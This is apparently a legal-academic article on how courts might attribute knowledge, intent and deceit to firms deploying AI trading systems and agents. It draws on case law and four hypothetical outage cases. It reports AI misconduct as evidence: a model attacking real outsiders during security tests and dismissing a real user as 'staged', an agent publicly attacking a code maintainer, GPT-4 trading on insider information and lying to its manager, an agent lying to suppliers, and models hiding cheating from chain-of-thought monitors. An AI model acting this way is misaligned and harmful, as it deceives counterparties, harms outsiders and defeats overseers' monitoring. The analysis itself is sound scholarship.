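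These experiments are much better evidence of what a system may do than of what it knows. To predict that a profit-seeking trading system will spoof, one needs to know only when spoofing is profitable, and Cartea and colleagues showed that anyone can check this with order book data before deploying the software. Similarly, a user who gives Mythos 5 a hard security task, open internet access and no filters can now foresee that it may attack outsiders.

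It is less clear how much UK AISI could have expected before the incident. On 21 July 2026, a week before it discovered the attack, UK AISI published an analysis in which every model tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its security evaluations. Willison, a widely read software blogger, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. UK AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what happened. These views are compatible, because some attempt to get round the rules was foreseeable, but a campaign of fake identities against a volunteer programmer was much less so. The *Quoine* judges similarly had to decide how precisely Boonen must have foreseen a buyer's mistake.

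The answer also depends on how closely the later use resembles the test. Ordinary users do not get Mythos 5 with its filters off, and a vending machine simulation is weak evidence of how an agent would behave at a bank. But such conduct has also occurred outside tests. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

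A high rate of misconduct in a test is a good reason to expect trouble in similar conditions, but a low rate may mean only that the model recognised the test or found the attack too difficult. Both results can be interpreted without deciding whether the system understood what it was doing.

In the replay experiment, Mythos 5 answered questions in one set of runs and attacked in another. Its answers establish that the edited summary contained enough information for it to work out that its victim was real, but not that it had done so in the runs where it attacked. A person who gave the same answer a minute before acting would normally still have it in mind, but nobody has shown that this is true of separate runs of a language model.

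The reasoning a model writes during an attack is closer to the event. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained some explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and the rest contained none. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a genuine user was active in a discussion, decided that the situation was "presumably staged", and considered how to plant hidden instructions there. A human who wrote that might appear to be deliberately ignoring the obvious. Yet Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

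The people who set up a test can also cause the model's mistake. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude was wrongly told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If Claude said in those incidents that the targets were imaginary, it was repeating what it had been told. In the July incident, Mythos 5 made the error itself and kept to it despite strong evidence against it in the summary.

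This makes the log in case D harder to interpret. Before the sale, the agent recorded that the buyer's system looked broken, which happened to be accurate. If the agent had been prone to the same kind of reasoning as Mythos 5, it might have recorded instead that the buyer was part of a simulation, or had a good reason to pay, and then made the same sale. A court that relied on the log would then find an apparent excuse instead of apparent knowledge.

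A reinforcement learning trader normally leaves no written reasoning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* compares uncertainty about how agents reach their decisions with human collusion, where nobody can verify whether executives coordinate by strategic calculation or by habit, and enforcement focuses on conduct. The comparison works for high prices and misleading orders, which others can observe, but not for an offence that depends on intent, such as spoofing in American law.

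## Other ways to find knowledge or intent

The programmer test has little to examine when nobody chose what a learned system did, yet many legal rules still depend on knowledge or intent. A court could treat the information inside the system as its deployer's knowledge, or look for a company's state of mind in how it sets up and runs its systems. Legislators could replace the mental element with a standard of care. Lawyers could also examine the system's logs and internal workings. The results vary considerably with the approach chosen in the four outage cases, where a learned system sells ETH at 250 times the market price to a buyer whose software bid by mistake.

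### Treating the system's information as the deployer's

The law already attributes employees' knowledge to their employers. If a sales clerk notices that a customer has misread a price, the law usually treats the employer as having noticed too. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) has notice of what the agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. Without this rule, a firm could profit by keeping bad news from its managers.

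Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for extending this rule to software in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). On their account, a program knows a fact for legal purposes if it has reliable and ready access to the fact and can use it in its work, even if the program isn't conscious. If a shop's ordering software holds a customer's new address, the shop knows the address, even if no employee has seen it.

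Imputation makes the most difference in case D, where an AI agent logged that the buyer's system looked broken and then made the sale. Under the *Quoine* majority's test, that entry has no effect because no person had read it. If the agent's knowledge is imputed to the firm, a court could hold the contract void at common law, as it would if a human dealer had made the same note. The firm might reply that "looked broken" expresses only a suspicion. In Singapore, that reply would probably just move the dispute to equity, which can give relief against a party who suspected a mistake and kept quiet.

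In case C, an automated test had found that the system would sell at absurd prices in an outage, so the firm would know this even though nobody had opened the report. It would be in the same position as the firm in case B, whose operator had read the report. But the report covers only how the system behaves in outages, so to find that the firm knew this buyer was mistaken, the court would have to combine it with the live data that showed an outage that night.

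Judges disagree about whether to combine facts that different people hold. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud where an estate agent had innocently made a false statement about a bungalow and only the owner knew the truth. But in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew. The case for combining facts is stronger when a firm's own computers hold them, because a program can easily compare them.

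Case A is harder for the buyer. The trading network's inputs included the bid of 10 BTC and perhaps the price on other exchanges. A court would infer that a human dealer who saw those figures realised something was wrong, because people draw that conclusion. But the network may have used the same figures to make the sale without any internal step that corresponds to recognising a mistake. A court would then impute knowledge of the figures to the firm, and the buyer would have to argue that the figures gave the firm reason to know of the mistake.

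The ordinary rule has an exception for disloyal agents. Under section 5.04 of the *Restatement*, an employer does not have notice of what an employee knows if the employee is acting against the employer and solely for his own purposes or someone else's. The usual example is a bookkeeper who steals from his employer. Even then, the employer has notice if it knowingly keeps a benefit from what the employee did.

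A deployer might invoke this exception when an agent has hidden something from it. In Apollo Research's demonstration, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The American exception would not apply there, because GPT-4 traded for the firm's profit and so was not acting solely for anyone else. Concealment matters more under an older explanation of imputation, which rests on the presumption that agents tell their principals what they know. That explanation makes an exception for frauds that no agent would report. The presumption fits software poorly, since a deployer can collect an agent's logs automatically.

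The exception fits better where the developer's interests conflict with the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a shopping agent told to buy a phonograph for under $450. It pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the company that provides the agent has a deal with the more expensive shop. The agent is partly serving the provider, but the user still gets a phonograph within budget, so a court might well find that the agent was not acting *solely* for the provider. In case D, the exception would not help the selling firm if it learned the facts in the morning and kept the bitcoin.

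Desai and Riedl object to using agency law for software. Legal agency begins when two parties agree that one will act for the other, and software cannot agree to anything. The law also relies on the threat of dismissal, lost pay and lawsuits to control human agents, and none of these deters a program. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also treat the missing consent as a basic flaw in comparing software to a legal agent. Desai and Riedl also worry that the comparison leads toward legal personality for programs, which Chopra and White expected sufficiently independent programs to need eventually. A company could then try to blame its program for the harm.

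These are good reasons not to call software an agent in the full legal sense, but they do not defeat a narrower rule that imputes knowledge to the principal, who can organise how information moves through the business. Desai and Riedl's comparison of human and software agents supports such a rule. They note that people can require software to pass on information with "little room to disobey", whereas a human employee has a great deal. If that is right, a deployer has less excuse for ignorance than an employer does. They are too optimistic about an agent's account of its own reasons, as GPT-4's false explanation showed, but a log of orders and incoming data does not depend on that account.

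The practical difficulty is how much a firm would know. Its servers may hold millions of entries, more than any person could read, and some of them will look damning after any loss. The *Restatement*'s requirement that the fact be material to the agent's duties partly limits this knowledge. A court could also require that the information was available to the system when it made the disputed trade, as the log entry was in case D.

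### A company's mind in the systems it runs

Large companies caused a similar problem long before AI, because their directors may know little about day-to-day operations. To address this, the Australian law professor Elise Bant proposed in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) that courts look for a company's state of mind in its systems instead of searching for a guilty individual. She calls this "systems intentionality".

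Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, illustrates the idea with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe to the end evidently means to bake a cake and knows the steps, whether he beats the eggs himself, uses a machine or leaves it to a daydreaming helper. If he keeps producing pancakes, it becomes hard to believe that he is trying to follow a cake recipe. He may still claim that something went wrong, for instance that his food processor broke, but he has to prove it.

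For a company, the court would begin with what the system does in practice, regardless of the written policy. It would consider the default settings, the safeguards the company left out and its response to complaints. Bant treats the conduct that a system coordinates as intended, because systems exist for a purpose. The court decides separately whether the company also intended a particular result, judging objectively from the system's features. She would take the company to know the features the system needs in order to work as designed, and would require a company that pleads accident or mistake to prove it.

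Mihailis Diamantis reached a similar position from philosophy in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He builds on a 1998 argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook of addresses as other people use their memory. Diamantis argues that algorithms can extend a company's mind in the same way, so the law should sometimes treat the company as knowing the information on its servers and intending its automated decisions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him and relies on it without hesitation. The live data on which a trading system acts is a good parallel, but a log that the firm never consults is a weaker one unless the agent itself uses earlier entries to decide what to do next.

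### The college that removed its safeguards

The most important judicial support for Bant's model is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Under the scheme at issue, the Australian government paid colleges directly for vocational courses, and students owed the government the fee plus 20% once a set date in each unit of study had passed. Captain Cook College found students through outside recruiters, who earned commission. Some of those enrolled were unsuited to the course or did not realise they had enrolled.

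The college had two controls that reduced this risk. Bant reports that around half the students withdrew before the fees became payable. The college removed both controls for enrolments between 7 September and 18 December 2015, and its earnings rose sharply.

The High Court of Australia decided the college's appeal together with *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), brought by a senior manager, and dismissed both. It held that the college's system was unconscionable and that Wills was liable because he knew the essential facts and took part. Wills was chief operating officer of the parent company and had been the college's acting chief executive for part of the period. The court attributed his knowledge to the parent in the ordinary way that a person's knowledge is attributed to a company.

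Two of the seven judges reasoned about the college's own state of mind much as Bant does. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Gordon reasoned that the college had introduced the controls because it knew what recruiters might do, so removing them showed that it meant to profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman accepted that the college did not want unsuitable students for their own sake, but found that it had chosen to enrol them as a means of making money. He would attribute the actions of automated processes to a company if senior people had authorised the system. Bant thinks this test is too restrictive if it covers only systems that managers formally approved, because harmful practices can develop without anyone approving them.

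It is unclear how far the decision reaches. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, an e-mail sent two days after the judgment, Bant (2024) pointed out that both judges had arguably framed their reasoning in terms that went well beyond the consumer statute. She has since argued that two more judges may have endorsed Gordon's analysis, while accepting that the court's support was "necessarily partial and constrained". *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), a notice from Bant's own university, the University of Western Australia, reports that a Victorian judge approved the model in April 2026 as a way to prove a public body's state of mind. The facts of *Productivity Partners* also made the reasoning fairly easy to accept, because people at the college knew what the controls were for and decided to remove them.

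The Federal Court's 2018 decision in *Cornerstone Investment*, about another college, is closer to the problem of learned systems. Bant explains that the regulator did not allege that any officer knew of any particular recruiter's misconduct, and no evidence showed that the college had given recruiters scripts for misleading people. But the college paid them commission for enrolments, gave them almost no training and none in consumer law, and paid for the laptops they offered as inducements. Justice Gleeson found that the system reflected "callous indifference" to consumer protection.

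A firm does something similar if it rewards a trading system for profit, does not penalize it for exploiting faulty counterparties, and leaves it unsupervised. The comparison is limited, because any manager can guess how an untrained recruiter on commission will behave, but without testing a network, it is much harder to guess what it will do when an order book empties.

### What the firm's arrangements reveal in the four cases

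This approach helps the buyer most in case B. The firm's operator knew how the system would behave in an outage, and the firm kept running it without a price limit. That resembles the college's decision to go without protection against a known risk. A court could find that the firm accepted sales to mistaken buyers as a source of profit. The buyer would not need evidence of the operator's motives, which the programmer test requires.

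The firm may have left the report in case C unread by mistake, but it would have to prove that. If its staff routinely leave such reports unopened, that neglect is part of how the firm operates, and the court need not accept ignorance as an excuse.

Case D depends on what the firm had arranged to happen when its agent detected a breakdown. If the agent could record the problem and go on trading, with no alarm and no rule to stop it, the firm had a system that would profit from other people's failures. A single log entry would not establish that the firm wanted this, and the result under Bant's model is uncertain. Diamantis's approach is better for the buyer, because it could treat the agent's processing of the warning as part of the company's thinking.

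The firm in case A has the best defence. It tested the system, found no sign of the problem, and can strengthen its position by fixing the fault promptly. But Bant's idea of a corporate mistake is hard to apply here. She identifies a mistake by comparing what happened with the terms of the system, as when a cook leaves out a step of the recipe. A learned system has no such terms beyond its objective and its training, and if the objective was profit, the sale at 10 BTC served it very well.

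Shane Herbst and Kanaga Dharmananda criticise the model in the Australian Law Journal (2026). They mainly object that it "asserts that a corporation knows things which it does not". They also think it could punish responsible companies, leaves open how to treat old systems a company has inherited, and is unlikely to improve regulation.

Bant would answer that the court considers audits and corrections as well as failures, and that a company can prove a mistake. This protects a careful company with good records, but it offers less protection for learned systems, because a company can test diligently, still miss a behaviour, and then have to prove that it did not know about it. The objection is therefore strong in case A but weak in case B, where the information had reached the person running the system.

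### Replacing intent with a standard of care

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would apply objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI programs lack intentions, so a rule that requires intent could protect everyone who uses them from liability. They also argue that a firm should not be able to lower its legal duties by replacing an employee with a program. Under their approach, the law could presume that the people and companies behind a program intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of using it, require them to take reasonable care, or make them liable regardless of care.

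Desai and Riedl, who otherwise doubt the agency comparison, agree that responsibility should stay with the companies behind the technology. Gabison and Xian point to existing American claims for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent, which courts could adapt. For these claims, a court must decide what a sensible deployer would have done, which is often easier than deciding what anyone knew.

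Under a duty of reasonable care, the firm would be liable in case B because it knew of the danger and did not set a price limit. It would probably also be liable in case C, because a reasonable firm would not ignore the result of its own safety test. In case D, the buyer would argue that an agent that could detect a breakdown should also have been set to stop or alert someone. The firm in case A would be liable only if a competent firm would have tested the system on an empty order book or capped its prices. After *Quoine*, a trading firm would find it difficult to claim that nobody could have foreseen an exchange outage.

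Singapore's current law of mistake has no such duty, so the legislature or a bold court would have to create one. The remedy might also differ. A buyer who paid 10 BTC for ETH worth 0.04 BTC has lost 9.96 BTC. If a court undoes the sale, he gets back the whole price and returns the ETH. If the court instead awards damages for carelessness and finds him equally careless, he may recover only 4.98 BTC.

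A reasonable-care standard loses more when intent is part of what makes the conduct wrong, as with spoofing in American law, because it cannot distinguish a spoofer from an honest trader who places and cancels the same order. Cartea and colleagues showed that an algorithm can learn to spoof from order book data, and a regulator could penalise a firm for failing to check whether its own algorithm would do so. That rule would be useful, but it would punish poor testing rather than intent, and would treat a firm that missed the problem much like one that had hoped for it.

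Presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts removes most of the meaning of "intent". Criminal courts have particular reason to resist this presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. In England, under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, juries may infer intention from consequences but are not legally required to.

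Ayres and Balkin's proposal is therefore most convincing for compensation, where the main question is who should bear a loss. For punishment, legislators could create separate offences of reckless or careless deployment and keep the existing ones for people who intend the harm. The public could then tell from a conviction what the defendant had done.

### Reading the system itself

Prosecutors could show the jury the written rules in Coscia's programs. A learned system leaves different evidence, and some of it is much more reliable than the rest. An action log records what data arrived, what order went out and when. An AI agent may also write out its reasoning as it works through a task. Interpretability tools examine the calculations inside the network.

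A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, so lawyers may be wrong to treat it as a confession. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently affected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

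The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. These models are old now, but the gaps in Mythos 5's written reasoning during the replayed attack give no reason to trust newer models' reasoning more.

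A model's written reasoning is more dependable evidence when the model cannot do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, those steps are part of the calculation and are hard to hide. A complicated scheme to mislead several suppliers might therefore show up in the written reasoning. Accepting an attractive bid is easy, so the remark in case D that the buyer's system looked broken may have played no part in the sale.

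Interpretability tools can sometimes check a model's account against its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the final digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation was false, but there was no motive to deceive. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, which is a poor rate for evidence on which a verdict might depend.

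A court could learn more in case D by rerunning the agent. Suppose experts run it 100 times from the moment before the sale, with all the signs of a breakdown in place, and it sells in 90 runs. They then remove those signs, keep the bid at 10 BTC and run it another 100 times. If it sells in only 10, the breakdown strongly affected its decision. If it still sells in 90, the price was probably enough on its own. This test requires an accurate reconstruction and the same version of the model, which the developer must have kept, but it doesn't depend on the agent's description of itself.

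Even a perfect reading would describe only the program, and a legal rule would still be needed to connect the program to what the firm knew or intended. This evidence is therefore most useful for supporting imputation or Bant's model. For imputation, only the information the system held matters, so the log in case D is useful even if the agent's stated reasons are unreliable. On Bant's model, the reruns show what kind of system the firm was operating. In cases B and C, ordinary access records may matter more than any of this evidence, because they can show who opened the test report.

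Relying on logs also gives firms a reason to keep fewer of them, or to train agents to reveal less in them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to leave the plans out while continuing to cheat. Courts can discourage firms from destroying logs by drawing inferences against those that do, but it is much harder to detect that training has made the logs less revealing.

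Desai and Riedl agree that a model's written steps may not be faithful, and doubt that an explanation should by itself imply liability. They suggest having agents explain a planned action before doing anything irreversible, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. In case D, such an explanation would have shown a person the warning. If he had approved the sale, the court could have relied on his knowledge without a new theory. Waiting for approval would be impractical for most trades, but a firm could require it for trades at prices far from the market.

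The table assumes, as before, that the buyer was mistaken about the price as a term of the contract. The column on reasonable care also assumes that the law has created a duty to take it.

| Case | Impute the system's information | Look at the company's systems | Require reasonable care | Read the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tests showed no problem | Buyer probably loses, because the firm held the prices but no finding of a mistake | Buyer probably loses if the firm proves it was unaware | Buyer wins if a competent firm would have tested for an outage or capped prices | Reruns can show how the system reacts to outages, but not that anyone knew |
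| B: operator read the warning | Depends on combining the report with that night's data | Buyer probably wins | Buyer wins | Access records show that the operator opened the report |
| C: nobody read the warning | Same as case B | Depends on whether the firm habitually ignored reports | Buyer probably wins | Access records show that the report existed and stayed unopened |
| D: agent logged a breakdown | Buyer probably wins | Uncertain on Bant's model, better for the buyer on Diamantis's | Buyer wins if the firm should have set the agent to stop or raise an alarm | The log shows that the warning was available, and reruns can test whether it affected the sale |

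## When a deployed agent makes false statements

In Andon Labs' simulation, a supplier cut its prices because Claude Opus 4.6 falsely claimed to be a loyal and exclusive customer. A real supplier would not need the law of mistake, because it could base its claim on the lie. It would have to show that the agent's words legally count as those of the firm that deployed it, and courts have begun to decide that question, mostly against the deployer. To prove deceit, it would also have to show that somebody had a dishonest state of mind, which is much harder when nobody at the firm has read what the agent wrote.

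### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. A chatbot there said that bereaved passengers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as it stated on a page the chatbot had linked to. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

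In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of an argument that the airline had not explained.

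Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require proof of dishonesty. It requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found a duty in the relationship between a business and its customer. He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare.

The tribunal member's finding of carelessness is less secure. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used, so he knew nothing about how it was built or tested. He relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence that Air Canada never tried. In an e-mail to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called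 the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and no court has to follow a small claims tribunal's decision.

### Google's own words

A more thorough decision came from Germany. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the German word for "scam" and Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. The results included an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes for some searches. The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

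On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview used its own words and structure and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one with influence over its algorithms. Google was still responsible even though users could check the links, just as a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it.

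Fault was irrelevant because the publisher relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets a person demand that someone stop interfering with his rights even if no one is at fault. The meaning of a statement also depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it, regardless of what the speaker intended. If the publisher had claimed damages under section 823, it would have had to prove intent or negligence.

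Google could invoke freedom of expression, but the judges gave that freedom little weight because the opinion at issue came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction.

A later court could still limit the ruling to companies that ignore a complaint. The publisher's lawyers had written to Google on 2 February, and a similar overview appeared on 10 February. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only when somebody pointed out a problem. They did not have to decide, because the publisher had pointed one out and Google had not compared the overview with its sources.

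The injunction is also provisional. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling*, reports that Google announced an appeal in June and described the errors as "specific and narrow". Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the judgment with LG Berlin II (2026), a trade mark decision issued days later. The trade mark owner in that case also argued that Google created new content and controlled its output, but the court reportedly treated the overviews as a format for search results. The two courts applied different areas of law, so both results could survive.

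*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. The theory would be less unusual if applied to a firm whose agent negotiates on its behalf. Google could at least argue that it was passing on what other websites had published, but a retailer whose purchasing agent invents a competing quote could not, because the quote came from its own agent.

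### Speaking on behalf of an English business

According to Enyo Law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce acknowledges in its July 2026 statement that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf. The Taskforce discusses two ways the system's statement could become that person's own. A business may hold the system out as speaking for it, as Air Canada did by putting a chatbot on its customer service pages. Or someone may adopt the output, for example by reading a draft and sending it to a client.

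Shoosmiths adds that a business may be liable if it expressly or impliedly represents that its chatbot is accurate. The firm suggests warning users that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong. A warning could help a business whose chatbot gives general information, because it makes blind reliance less reasonable. It is much less useful for an agent that negotiates contracts, because a retailer can hardly ask suppliers to deal with its agent and also tell them to disregard what the agent says.

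The statement that Lavy and colleagues drafted for the Taskforce does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so the statement may still be influential. It concerns people who did not set out to cause harm, but Burges Salmon notes that it includes deceit.

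### Deceit when nobody has read the statement

Suppose a retailer's AI agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered the same goods for £8 each. No such offer exists. The supplier lowers its price from £10 to £9 on 1,000 items and so loses £1,000. To succeed in deceit in England, it must prove that:

1. the retailer made a false representation to it;
2. the retailer knew that the representation was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true;
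3. the retailer intended the supplier to rely on it; and
4. the supplier did rely on it and lost money as a result.

Only the second element is a serious problem. The invented quote is a false statement of fact, and the retailer held the agent out as its negotiator. The retailer presumably meant suppliers to act on what the agent told them, since that is the purpose of negotiating. The supplier can prove reliance if its records show that it cut the price because of the quote.

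The leading case on deceit is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's directors stated in a prospectus that the company had the right to use steam power, but it needed official consent, which it largely failed to get. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed deceit because they honestly believed the statement, even if they had no good grounds for it. A careless person is therefore not liable in deceit unless he was also indifferent to the truth.

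Lord Herschell described fraud as including a false statement made "without belief in its truth". He was considering people who knew what they were saying. A firm that reasonably trusts its system generally believes that its messages are true, even if nobody has considered a particular one. The supplier could argue that an unread message still fits Herschell's description, since nobody at the retailer believed that a competitor had offered the goods for £8. But that reading would make every false statement from an automated system fraudulent, however carefully the firm had tested the system.

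The Taskforce takes a narrower view. Slaughter and May reports that, under the Taskforce's statement, a person is liable in deceit for an AI system's output if he knew enough about the parameters of the representation and intended others to rely on it, or if he was reckless. So he need not have seen the actual words. If the retailer's manager instructed the agent to mention a lower competing offer in every negotiation, whether or not there was one, he knew what sort of lie it would tell, even if he did not know the price or wording it would use.

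An instruction to do "whatever it takes", like the one given to Opus 4.6, is more ambiguous. The manager may have meant hard bargaining and never thought of lies, which would make him at most careless. Or he may have realised that the agent might lie and not minded. To prove the second, the supplier would need evidence such as an earlier complaint or a remark to a colleague. If the manager asked only for a good price and did not suspect that the agent might invent quotes, the deceit claim fails.

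Older cases about human agents support this distinction. In *Ludgater v Love* (1881), a farmer hid from his son that his sheep had rot, a disease. The son innocently sold them as sound, and the father was liable for fraud. In *Armstrong v Strain*, by contrast, the owner of the bungalow knew the truth but had not planned for the estate agent to say anything false. A deployer who deliberately feeds an agent false information resembles the farmer, while one who merely has the correct information in another department is closer to the owner of the bungalow.

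If a human buyer had invented the quote, the supplier would not need to prove the manager's state of mind. The buyer would have committed deceit, and the retailer would be vicariously liable, which means liable for its employee's wrong even without any fault of its own. A program cannot commit a wrong for which its user could be vicariously liable, so the retailer may be better off using a program that makes false statements than employing a person who lies. This is a good reason for courts to take a broad view of recklessness.

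Reliance also becomes harder to prove if the supplier has automated its side. In *SKAT v Solo Capital*, the Danish tax authority alleged that it had paid refunds because of false claims. According to Mondaq, its largely automated system paid any claim submitted in the correct form, and the employee who processed the claims did not have to analyse what they represented. The English court found no human reliance. English law also recognises reliance by a system if its designers assumed that whoever entered the information was vouching for its truth, but the authority did not prove that its system worked that way. A supplier whose pricing program responds to competing quotes would need evidence of how the program was meant to treat those quotes.

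### The investor messages

The Law Commission's 2025 paper on AI and the law gives a criminal law example in which an AI system learns that false statements persuade people to invest, and sends them without anyone reading them first. Unlike the retailer, the firm using the system may have given no instruction that could be taken as permission to lie. The system could have learned the tactic from a reward for new investment, much as a market maker can learn to spoof from a reward for profit.

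The obvious English offence is in section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which carries up to ten years in prison. It applies to a person who knowingly or recklessly makes a statement that is false or misleading in a material respect. He must also either intend the statement to induce somebody to enter into an investment agreement, or to exercise or refrain from exercising rights under an investment, or be reckless about whether it may do so.

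The prosecution would have little difficulty proving inducement, because the firm deployed the system to attract investors, and anyone who sends an investor a sales message knows it may lead to a sale. The false claim must also matter to an investment decision, and a claim that persuades people to invest probably does.

Knowledge would be much harder to prove. Suppose the system sends investors messages that a fund has never had a losing year, when it lost 12% in 2022. The manager who runs the system may know about the loss, but he does not know that the firm is telling investors otherwise. To convict him of knowingly making a false statement, a jury would have to find that he knew what was in the messages or had deliberately avoided finding out. The system's access to the correct figure would not be enough.

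Recklessness is a better basis for a prosecution, but it also has a subjective part. Since *R v G* (2003), English criminal courts have generally required that the defendant was aware of a risk and that it was unreasonable for him to take it. The result would depend on what the manager had learned:

| What the manager knew | Knowledge that the messages were false | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| He had checked a large sample and found nothing false | No | Probably not |
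| He knew only that language models sometimes make things up | No | Depends on whether sending them unchecked was unreasonable |
| An investor had complained of a false claim, and he left the system running | Only if he knew that the system was still making the claim | Probably |
| He avoided the message log because he suspected what was in it | Probably, as wilful blindness | Yes |

Most real managers would be in the second row. Almost everyone who uses language models knows that they can produce false statements, so awareness of some risk is easy to prove. The argument would then be about whether the manager acted reasonably, and a jury could consider how easy it would have been to compare each message with the fund's published results. Section 89 could therefore apply widely. But knowing that software makes errors is different from suspecting that it has learned to mislead people, and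 a jury might not be sure that the manager was aware of that second risk.

The case could also fail earlier, because the offence applies to a person who "makes" a statement. A manager who switched the system on might deny making a statement that he neither wrote nor saw. The Taskforce's ideas of holding out and adoption fit the firm more naturally than the manager, because investors received the statement in the firm's name. Those ideas come from civil law, and a criminal court may be reluctant to apply them to an individual facing prison.

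Once somebody reads the messages, the firm can less easily claim ignorance. Section 89 also applies to a person who dishonestly conceals material facts, subject to the same inducement requirement. If the manager discovers the false claim about 2022 and says nothing, hoping investors will not withdraw their money, he could commit the offence at that point. The prosecution would not have to prove that he was responsible for the original messages.

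### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Prosecutors might prefer to charge the firm, but in England they would normally still need a guilty person. Traditionally, a company has the state of mind of the people who are its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a store charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised because the manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that he was too junior to be Tesco's directing mind, so his failure was not the company's. In a 2018 case about Barclays, a High Court judge held that even the chief executive and the finance director were not the bank's directing mind for the transaction at issue, because the board had not given them full authority over it.

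In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), the Privy Council held that a court can treat the knowledge of someone other than a company's directing mind as the company's own if the purpose of a statute requires it. It therefore attributed an investment manager's knowledge of a share purchase to his company. But the rule still requires a person who had the relevant knowledge.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added an easier way to convict a company. If a senior manager commits one of a list of economic crimes, including the section 89 offence, while acting within his actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is somebody with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, so a head of sales may well qualify, but the technician who maintains the messaging system would not. If the head of sales was reckless about the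 investor messages, the company can now be convicted alongside him. The 2023 rule does not apply if neither he nor any other senior manager was reckless.

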